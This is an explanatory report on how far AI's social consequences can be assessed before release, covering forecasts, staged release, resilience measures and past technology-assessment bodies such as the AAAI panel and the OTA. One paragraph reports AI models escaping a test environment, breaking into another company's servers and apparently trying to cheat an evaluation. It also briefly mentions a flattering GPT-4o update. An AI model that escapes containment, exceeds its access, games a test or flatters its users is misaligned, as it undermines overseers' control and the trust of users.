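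Much of what people value most happens outside paid work. With more time, they could raise children with less strain, look after ageing parents and see more of their friends. They could also make music or study history for its own sake. People could still enjoy these things even if AI did some of them better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy playing each other. Care may be even less affected, because a grandmother who wants to see her grandson won't be satisfied with an AI in his place, even if it is better at conversation.

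The optimistic case depends on everyone having a secure income, and on people finding roles in which others rely on them. Marienthal shows that free time alone doesn't create such roles, and the American trial suggests that people with a little more money and time don't automatically turn to study or care. But both groups lived in societies organised around jobs. Schools, clubs and families might adapt over a generation, as they did to retirement, which was rare before the twentieth century. People who lost their work during the transition could have a much harder time than their grandchildren.

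### Why tests before release miss these effects

Tests before release usually examine a model's answers, perhaps with a few thousand people over a few weeks. Kirk and colleagues would have reached the wrong conclusion about warm models if they had stopped after the first conversation. Rismanchian and colleagues found that students' odds of a correct answer fell by about 2.6% per quarter, a decline too small for an ordinary one-term trial to detect.

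Rare harms become visible only when there are many users. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would affect 10,000 people in a billion, but a trial with 2,000 participants would have only about a 2% chance of including anyone affected.

Changes in social norms are harder still to test, because both groups in a randomised trial live in the same society. If a student's classmates all use chatbots for homework, she may feel she has to as well. If a lonely man's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, he has fewer people to call, even if he never uses one himself. Comparing users with non-users would miss both effects. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing measurements can't show whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population, because usage records don't show what people could do without AI.

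## Can the consequences be known before a system is released?

Researchers can learn some of a model's consequences before its release, mainly effects on individual users that appear within weeks. Effects on employment, politics or the skills of a generation are much harder to foresee, because they depend on how millions of people and firms respond over years. Researchers try to anticipate these effects by collecting expert forecasts, scoring jobs by how much of the work AI could speed up, writing scenarios and measuring how well a society could cope.

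### Expert forecasts

The usual method is to ask many informed people for probabilities and take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, who answered in April and May 2026. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of predicting political events unusually well.

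The institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

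The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so someone who held exactly the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The definition of AGI is also much stricter than that of near-human AI. A system could match the median lawyer, accountant and programmer, and disrupt all three professions, years before it met the AGI definition.

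Karger and colleagues asked more directly about consequences in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents first forecast the American economy given everything they expected to happen, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

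| Median forecast for 2050 | Recent value | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The economists and AI experts disagree more about growth than about labor force participation. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expect unemployment of 8% and the economists expect 6%. No group's median forecast comes close to the tenfold acceleration in growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible.

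Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. In the slow scenario they expect 59.2%, which is still a decline, partly because the population is ageing. With about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. These figures are medians, so they don't show how uncertain the economists are. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario imply roughly a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050, which would mean more than 40 million people had left it.

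The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the category of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. They reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for opinions, and people with strong views about AI may be more willing to complete such a long survey about it.

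### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity and about how well language models would do on standard tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given a 21% chance to the score models later achieved in mathematics, 25% to the one on a broad academic exam and 44% to the one in reading comprehension. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

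*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found, however, that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. An assessor therefore can't solve the problem by consulting only one of them.

The 2026 panel may have made the same mistake. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a newer model.

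Predictions about society have sometimes instead overestimated how quickly AI would change it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still struggle to hire enough radiologists. One wrong prediction doesn't establish a pattern, and most forecasts of AI's social effects, including those of Karger and colleagues, concern 2030 or later, so nobody yet knows how accurate they are.

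### Which jobs are exposed?

Exposure measures estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. In a widely used version by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, raters judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task in a job takes. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half if it would need additional software. Suppose a paralegal has ten equally important tasks. If a model could halve the time for four of them alone, and for another four with extra software, the job scores (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 60%.

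The score does not predict job losses, because a firm whose paralegals work faster may take on more cases. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, using an earlier method, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. This was an estimate of what machines might become able to do, though many readers took it as a prediction of mass unemployment. American employment grew over the following decade.

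Karger and colleagues asked their economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and found no relationship between the answers and Eloundou's exposure scores. The scores were also unrelated to how the answers changed under rapid AI progress. This is weak evidence against exposure scores, because each economist ranked only 10 of 43 groups of occupations, so each group got only about 16 opinions. But it shows that economists who think about particular jobs don't simply expect the exposed ones to shrink.

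Exposure scores are more useful after release, because researchers can use them to choose which occupations to study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed such scores to compare young workers in exposed occupations with their peers. Raters have to update the scores as AI improves, since a task that was beyond a model in 2023 may be easy for one in 2026.

### Scenarios

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail to work out its consequences. It can be useful even if it is unlikely. For example, a finance ministry could estimate how its budget would change if the labour share fell from 55% to 45%, as economists expect under rapid progress. A state that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15% would lose revenue worth 1.5% of national income. The ministry could prepare for that loss without knowing which model would cause it, or when.

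Detailed scenarios can seem more probable than they are. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 33% chance of happening. The choice of scenarios also affects survey answers. Even in the slow scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, so no scenario matched the views of respondents who expected AI to stall. Respondents also had to choose a single best match, although AI might advance rapidly in software and slowly in robotics.

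METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect scenarios with capability evaluations by asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Assessors need estimates like these because they can infer little about the effects on society from a high score on a test of AI research alone. METR presented the survey as a pilot, and 18 people are too few to establish much.

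### Trials with people

A randomised trial gives the best evidence of how a particular model affects its users, because people who get the model should otherwise resemble those who don't. A developer can run one with volunteers before release. The main practical problem is how long a trial takes. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory biology in a randomised trial in mid-2025, and published the results in February 2026. By then people were using newer models, which might have helped the novices more.

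Researchers could save some of this time by recruiting volunteers and agreeing on methods before a model is ready. They could also release early results while they finish the analysis. But they can't make the effects appear sooner, so a trial that follows students for a school year may still produce results about an outdated model. Those results are useful if the new model works in much the same way, which someone would have to check.

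### How well could a society cope?

The same model could do much more damage in one country than in another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three factors that explain the difference. Vulnerability consists of background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy dependence on online services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock, for example with emergency teams and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity comes from longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training more security specialists.

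Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia. One of their indicators of adaptive capacity was the share of government bodies that met the required cybersecurity practices, which was only 15% in 2024. If a developer had a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, many of the other 85% would probably be slow to fix flaws that attackers found with it. Knowing this, the developer could give Australian defenders access first, or make the model refuse more requests. The government would also know where to spend money, whichever model came next.

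But Gandhi and colleagues could not judge how bad 15% is, because they had not defined an adequate level or collected comparable figures for other countries. The result also depends on how strict the requirements are. Other indicators conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet 30.5% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the indicators into an overall score. Some of the evidence is also thin, including a B- that "CLAUDE", apparently the AI model, gave Australia's chemical and biological emergency plan.

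The prototype covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, though Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending it to problems such as emotional dependence and loss of skills. For unemployment, an assessor might measure how long benefits last and what share of state revenue comes from taxes on wages. Researchers would then have to show that countries with better scores cope better.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They used 16 indicators, such as whether a company provides a way to halt an agent quickly and whether it reports incidents publicly. As an example, they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on each indicator. Coverage was strongest where safety also helps to sell products, as with security tools, and weaker on duties to shut agents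 down in an emergency, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents.

Public documents show only what a company has chosen to disclose. Microsoft may do useful things that it doesn't mention, and outsiders can't verify that it does everything it describes. Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether companies that score well have fewer or less serious incidents, a link that would make the scores valuable to a regulator.

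### One model among many

A release decision is usually about one model, but the largest effects come from many models over years of use. Suppose six companies sell similar models, and law firms using them hire 60,000 fewer trainees over five years. If one company had withheld its model, most of its customers would have bought a rival's, and perhaps only 1,000 more trainees would have been hired. Six careful assessors, each studying one model, could correctly conclude that its release would reduce hiring by 1,000, but their estimates would add up to only 6,000 of the 60,000.

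Concentrated power is even harder to trace to a single release. A government might come to depend on AI through hundreds of purchases, each of which made a service cheaper. Forecasts such as those of Karger and colleagues cover all AI in the American economy, so a developer can't use them to work out what its next model would add.

Environmental planners have dealt with a similar problem. One new road may do little harm to a region's wildlife, but fifty would do a great deal. A 2001 European Union directive therefore requires environmental assessments of many public plans and programmes, in addition to those for individual projects.

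Some harms come from a single model or product. If a companion app makes users feel guilty for leaving, an assessor can study that harm without studying the whole industry. The same is true of the first model that can break into well-defended networks, because if its developer held the model back, no rival could supply that ability.

### Assessing all the models together

One answer is to assess frontier models as a class, perhaps once a year. Assessors could combine forecasts, employment statistics and trials to examine what would happen if systems with these abilities spread through the economy. This is a much better way to assess unemployment and concentrated power than a report on each model. It would also spare developers from each repeating the same study of the labour market.

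Nobody has to act on the findings of a general assessment. If the assessors conclude that AI is making it too hard for young people to start a career, each developer can correctly reply that withholding its own model would change almost nothing. A general assessment is therefore more useful to governments than to developers, because governments can change taxes, training or the rules for a whole industry.

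An annual report could also be out of date for most of the year, since AI made most of the progress predicted for an eight-month period within three weeks of the 2026 survey's opening. Assessors could handle sudden jumps better by starting a new study whenever a model passed an agreed level of ability, but a study that began after the model's release would come too late to prevent irreversible harms.

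### Releasing in stages

A developer can instead release a model to a small group, watch what happens and expand access only if the results are acceptable. Medical researchers test new drugs in much the same way. Expanding to larger groups reveals rarer harms. A trial of 2,000 people would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000, but a stage with 300,000 users has about a 95% chance of including someone affected. Someone still has to notice the harm and connect it to the model.

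Developers also have to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. A small number of users had tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Useful warnings can also come from outside the company. Dai and colleagues found that posts about emotional dependence in an online ChatGPT forum rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. Developers' own usage data could provide earlier warnings if somebody examined it for harm.

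Staged release works best for harms that appear quickly and stop when the model is withdrawn. It does little about slow effects, because a developer is unlikely to wait five years between stages to see whether firms still train junior lawyers. Early customers may also be more careful than later ones. While one developer waits, its rivals may release similar models to everyone, so society changes anyway and the cautious developer loses business.

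Some harms could also happen during the first stage, since a single user with access to a dangerous model might start an epidemic. A developer that has published a model's weights can't go back to an earlier stage.

### Building resilience

If prediction is so unreliable, governments could concentrate on preparing for whatever happens, for example by fixing insecure software, stockpiling medicines and strengthening support for people who lose their jobs. Much of this would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled. Gandhi and colleagues also cite Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, who argue for adaptation because cheaper training will let more developers build powerful models without safeguards, so restrictions on today's leading models will protect people less and less.

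Preparation has limits even for gradual harms. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a programme offering displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for retraining, and 72% supported it. The economists expected it to add about 2.8 million people to the labour force by 2030 under rapid AI progress, raising the participation rate by one percentage point. Their forecasts of that rate for 2030 differ by 2.2 points between the slow and rapid scenarios, so retraining would close less than half of the gap. Several doubted that such programmes could keep up if AI improved faster than people could retrain.

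Resilience does not remove the need to predict. A stockpile of antibiotics is useless against a cyberattack, so a government still has to judge which dangers to prepare for. Preparation also tends to get too little money, because its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation gains enough to pay for it.

Simons and colleagues also mention the objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. A developer could release a harmful product and then blame a school or hospital for being unprepared. Making developers pay for some of the preparation, or compensate the people they harm, would answer part of this objection.

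Responding after release is not enough when harms are irreversible. Even a well-prepared health service could not bring back people killed by an engineered disease, though it could save many other victims. A population that had lost the means to remove its government might never regain them. For dangers like these, someone has to decide whether to allow access to the model before it is available to anyone who could misuse it, including people inside the company.

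To make that decision, the assessor has to find out whether the model would give people a dangerous ability they lack, and whether existing defences would stop them from using it. This doesn't require a forecast of the whole economy. Capability evaluations and trials can help with the first question, and measures of coping and adaptive capacity with the second. The answers will still be uncertain, because testers can overlook an ability and defences may fail under attack. A rule strict enough to stop most dangerous models would also hold back some harmless ones and the good they would have done.

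## How well have scientific societies and parliamentary advisers assessed technology in advance?

Scientists and legislators have tried to foresee the effects of new technology for more than fifty years, and enough time has passed to check some of their work. In one of the most instructive cases, a panel of AI researchers considered human-level AI in 2008, when hardly anyone expected it soon.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

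In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Under its ambitious terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, members were to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities and whether its successes could disrupt society. They were also to respond to fears of losing control of machines, examine socioeconomic, legal and ethical issues, and suggest what researchers could do in advance.

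The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the 2005 robot car race; Andrew Ng, who later led AI research at Google and Baidu; and Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist. The panel split into three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of AI and the control of intelligent machines, Milind Tambe the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz the group on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

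*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the findings that August. Most members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group thought that novelists, futurists and the public dwelt on such ideas and overlooked more practical problems. It suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable about them. But members also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was.

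The panel took misuse more seriously. Tambe's group imagined malicious software that could learn and reason, gather personal data from many sources and act secretly after long preparation. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but the panel thought researchers should work on defences before there was evidence of any. Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unexpected damage, and what would happen as machines advised on medical treatment or chose targets for weapons. The group also asked how people would respond to machines that seemed to care about them but had no feelings.

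### How the panel's judgments have aged

Much of this was good foresight. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a newspaper summary of a recent Stanford study, reports that criminals use cloned voices for fraud and extortion. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release; the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Stanford study also claims that some decisions to launch lethal strikes in current wars have involved no human. Researchers now run trials on machines that seem to care, as Kirk and colleagues did with their warm and cold chatbots.

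The panel's scepticism about loss of control is harder to judge. There has been no intelligence explosion and no large-scale loss of control. In July 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking ability. A hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off is a poor guide to how the models would behave for ordinary customers, but the incident was still a real loss of control.

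No one can show that the panel was wrong, because it gave no probabilities or dates. "Low likelihood" could mean one in ten or one in a million, within a decade or within a century. A member who thought there was a 2% chance of catastrophe could accurately call it unlikely, but few people would be comfortable crossing a bridge that had a 2% chance of collapsing. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had to give numbers, so it was possible to check their forecasts and find that they had underestimated AI's progress.

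Scepticism was reasonable in 2009 as a forecast for the next ten years. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, and the methods behind today's models were still unproven. The panel's proposal to reassure the public is much harder to defend. It recommended preparing for criminal AI without waiting for evidence, but recommended reassurance as well as research for loss of control, which was just as hypothetical at the time. The panel may have treated them differently because malware already existed, but a lack of precedents is a poor reason to tell people not to worry.

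AI researchers also had an interest in the answer, since frightened voters might support restrictions on AI research. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anxiety about losing control of AI could slow or stop research that would benefit humanity. The question is fair, but AI researchers are not the best people to answer it alone.

### Who was missing

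Nearly every member of the panel was an AI researcher. A few had expertise in a second field, such as Edwina Rissland in law and Greg Cooper in medicine. But the panel included no labour economist, trade unionist, historian of technology, civil servant or representative of the public.

The interim report has gaps in the same fields as the group's membership. Although the terms of reference mentioned socioeconomic issues, the report doesn't cover what AI might do to jobs, wages or the ownership of wealth. It mentions that hostile governments might use AI in attacks, but not that governments might use it to control their own citizens. Waltz's group recognised part of the problem and recommended involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars in later work. AAAI's page about the study offers only the interim report and a set of slides, not a final report that could have filled these gaps.

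### The other Asilomar meeting

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar mainly because it was a beautiful place to think, but also for its history. In 1975 molecular biologists met there to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists largely complied with this voluntary moratorium. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Some experiments would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments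 would have to wait. In June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into conditions for its grants.

The biologists acted quickly, and their effort worked partly because the participants ran the laboratories in question and could stop the experiments themselves, and because many of them depended on public grants. The AAAI panel had no comparable control over AI. Horvitz and Selman also noted that the biologists faced sudden advances, while AI was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". That contrast has since weakened.

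The feared epidemics never came, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence accumulated. Nobody can tell whether the early rules prevented an accident or were never needed. They kept the decision reversible while scientists learned more, but delayed some useful research.

Critics objected that the scientists had set the agenda alone. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, and concentrated on laboratory safety, which biologists knew how to handle. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. But outsiders had some influence on the meeting. By several accounts, the biologists became more willing to accept strict rules after lawyers told them they could be liable for accidents.

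In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, temporarily stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. It appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They questioned scientists on both sides for several months, then let the research go ahead with some extra precautions. Their decision was close to the experts' own, which suggests that lay people can handle a technical question if they have time and someone to answer their questions. The decision also gave local people a better reason to accept the laboratories.

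### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz decided that the AAAI panel's questions were too large for a single study, so he proposed a series of studies over a century. Stanford University accepted the proposal in 2014. A standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, recruits a new panel every five years to assess how AI is developing and affecting people's lives. Horvitz's list of possible topics was much broader than the 2009 report and included the distribution of work, threats to democracy from automated persuasion, and the psychology of living with intelligent machines. He still expected slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for example, to matter more than the dangers some people feared.

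The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, appeared in September 2021. Its main theme was AI's mixed reception in society, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). OpenAI launched ChatGPT 14 months after the report, and the latest panel admits that the 2021 panel didn't foresee it. One question in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the latest report, is why the field's insiders underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

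Experts may have underestimated larger language models partly because they knew the flaws of existing ones well and assumed that larger ones would share them. Adding outsiders to the panel wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did even worse than the experts on this point. A wider membership is more likely to improve a panel's account of society than its predictions about the technology.

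The third report, by a panel under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's main conclusions, including that risks people once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging, and that the public has had little say in how AI is developed and used. The AAAI panel of 2009, by contrast, wanted to correct the public's fears. Sheila McIlraith, who chairs AI100's standing committee, was a member of the 2009 panel.

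The new report also covers much more than computer science. In one experiment it cites, the share of people who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12% when they could delegate a task to AI and give it a general goal, such as making more money. In another, people who heard that AI was replacing jobs took less part in politics, which is worrying if workers need political influence to protect themselves. The report also cites Pew Research Center survey results in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts may be right, but a panel of experts is likely to be more optimistic than the people it writes about.

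Wooldridge's panel thinks scaling is reaching its limits, because good training data is scarce and the cost of training a leading model has risen from about $5 million to nearly $500 million in five years. It expects more of the next advances to come from efficient algorithms and from models that reason before answering, a prediction readers can check in 2031. This is plausible, but the previous panel underestimated scaling. Large committees can also contradict themselves. Infobae notes that one chapter reports no effect of AI in the economic statistics beyond investment and share prices, while another treats American productivity growth in 2025 as an early sign of an effect.

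Five years is a long gap between reports on this subject, and the panel warns that its report will be out of date by the time people read it. The AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics that began within AI100, partly fills that gap. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition and has chapters on the economy, education, medicine and public opinion as well as the technology. Annual figures show trends sooner, but people still have to interpret them.

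### The 2025 AAAI panel and the national academies

AAAI returned to the future of AI in 2025. A panel of 24 researchers under Francesca Rossi, then the society's president, covered 17 topics and surveyed 475 members of the AI community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Its main purpose was different from that of 2008. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), by the CCC, an American consortium of computing researchers, quotes the panel's aim of defining the research challenges that remain in making AI "more capable and reliable". Effects on society were a smaller part of the work.

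The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that about three quarters of those surveyed thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. Two thirds of respondents worked at universities, and just over half were in North America. Academics are less likely than developers to exaggerate for commercial reasons, but they see the most capable models later. About 70% of respondents opposed halting work on AGI until people could fully control it. Their expertise helps them judge whether control is possible, but not whether everyone else should accept the risk.

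National academies are slower and more formal. In the United States, the National Academies appoint committees of unpaid experts, check them for conflicts of interest and have outsiders review the draft. Congress ordered a study of AI and the workforce in January 2021, and the committee published it in November 2024, by which time ChatGPT had appeared. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the payroll study of young workers, and Tom Mitchell, another member of the 2008–2009 AAAI panel, led the committee. Unlike that panel, it brought together economists and computer scientists. It concluded that the effects on jobs were uncertain and depended partly on people's choices, and it asked for better and faster data.

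In March 2025, another National Academies committee reported that existing AI tools could help to design simple things such as toxins, but could not design a new virus. In September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. They had started from a known virus, and their viruses posed no danger to people, so this was far from designing a virus that could cause a pandemic. But anyone who relied on the committee's finding would have had to reconsider it within six months.

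### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the late 1960s members of the US Congress had to vote on projects such as a supersonic airliner, and they relied heavily for technical advice on the government departments that wanted the money. In 1972 they created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as their own source of advice. The OTA had about 200 staff at its largest and produced some 750 reports and papers before it closed in 1995.

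Congressional committees asked for most of the studies, so the reports already had readers who wanted them, but the office was less free to study dangers that no committee had noticed yet. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided which studies to approve. This made it difficult for either party to use the office against the other.

For each major study, the staff appointed an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. A panel on energy, for instance, might include an oil executive and an environmental campaigner. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts but did not have to agree with the result, for which the staff took responsibility. One important advantage over seeking consensus was that opponents could point out mistakes but could not make the staff weaken the conclusions to get everyone's agreement.

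The reports usually gave Congress a set of options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. If the office had studied an AI that does the work of junior lawyers, it might have estimated how many jobs were at risk and how far legal fees would fall. It might then have compared paying firms to train juniors, requiring a human lawyer to sign each document, and doing nothing. Congress would have decided how much to value cheaper legal advice. The method separates prediction from judgment about as well as any institution has managed, but imperfectly, because staff still chose which options to include and an option that no one has analysed rarely becomes law.

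Some of the office's forecasts held up. In 1984 it studied robots and computers in factories. It did not expect them to cause mass unemployment nationwide in the near term, but warned of serious problems in industrial regions such as the Midwest. American manufacturing employment stayed at roughly 17 to 18 million until 2000. A correct forecast about factory robots is weak evidence that the same method would work for near-human AI, which could affect most occupations at once.

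The office could also influence laws. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Another of its papers was attacked by President Reagan's government, which was promoting a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles. In that 1984 paper, the physicist Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, concluded that the chance of such a shield was too remote to base policy on.

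Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, and its critics said that it duplicated the work of other agencies and took too long, often 18 months or more for a full study. Some Republicans, notably the congressman Amo Houghton, tried to save it, but Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Having both parties on its board had protected the office from many accusations of bias, but that was not enough to save it when few voters had heard of it.

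### Its successors

European parliaments were setting up similar offices around the time Congress was losing interest in its own. Germany's, known as TAB, has advised the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so its staff are not parliamentary employees. The Bundestag's research committee approves the topics, and the parties try to agree on them.

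TAB can work quickly. Early in 2023 the research committee asked for a study of ChatGPT, and TAB published it that April, less than six months after the chatbot's release. The study explained how language models work and discussed their possible effects on education, science and other fields. To finish in time, TAB had to rely largely on the little research that had been published. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, so the study could inform new rules but not the decision to release the chatbot.

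The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of the OTA's work. GAO began technology assessments in 2002 with a study of biometric border checks, and created a separate science and technology team in 2019. Like the OTA, the team offers policy options, which often include leaving things as they are. GAO has strong rights to see federal agencies' records but little power to demand those of private companies.

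In April 2025, GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It could not say with confidence how much energy and water the technology used, because developers disclosed too little. Nor could it assess the risks to people with confidence, because the technology was changing quickly and companies kept important technical details private. It listed encouraging developers to report more as one option. An agency that can't get figures for electricity use would also have difficulty judging what an unreleased model can do.

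Politicians have often proposed reviving the OTA. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how to run government, recommended expanding GAO's team and Congress's research service instead. GAO already has staff and experience, so expanding it would be easier than reviving the OTA. But it has no equivalent of the OTA's board, which gave members of both parties a direct role in choosing studies.

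### Access, speed and power

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the OTA by funding it. The act also lets the OTA's board subpoena documents and witnesses, which could bring out a developer's test results before a release. To test a model independently, the office would also need engineers, computing power and secure access to the model, and it would have to know that the model existed before it could ask about it.

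The time an assessment takes depends heavily on the type of study, so delay is a less fundamental weakness than it seems. TAB needed a few months and the National Academies nearly four years, mostly because TAB was summarising existing knowledge while the National Academies were seeking a reviewed consensus. A parliamentary office could publish a short assessment quickly and revise it as evidence came in. More frequent publication would make mistakes more common, so readers would need to know how confident the assessors were. Giving probabilities would help, as would revisiting old predictions, which Wooldridge's panel did with those from 2021.

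Many of the most important questions don't require access to an unreleased model. To find out how law firms train their juniors, or how long a state could pay benefits if tax revenue from wages fell, an assessor needs good records and people who understand the institutions. This work could begin years before a particular system exists and remain useful through several generations of models. Parliamentary offices are well suited to it because committees can call witnesses from many parts of society and will have to vote on the remedies.

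Power is the hardest thing for an adviser to acquire. The report on lie detectors led to a law only after five years, which would be too long to wait with a dangerous AI model, and Carter's paper did not stop the missile-defence programme. But if advisers had the authority to block a release, each side would fight over their appointments and findings, and they would find it harder to present options impartially if one of those options was their own veto. It makes more sense for advisers to inform a separate body that can act. Until that body or its advisers can examine unreleased models, however, they will have to rely on what the companies tell them.

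## Should the companies that build the systems assess them?

Developers have information about their models that nobody else can get, including the training data, unfinished versions, unpublished test results and records of customer use. If law firms began handing whole briefs to a model instead of asking it to comment on drafts, its developer could see the change within days, while a parliamentary office might wait two years for hiring figures. The developer can also act on what it finds by retraining the model or postponing its release.

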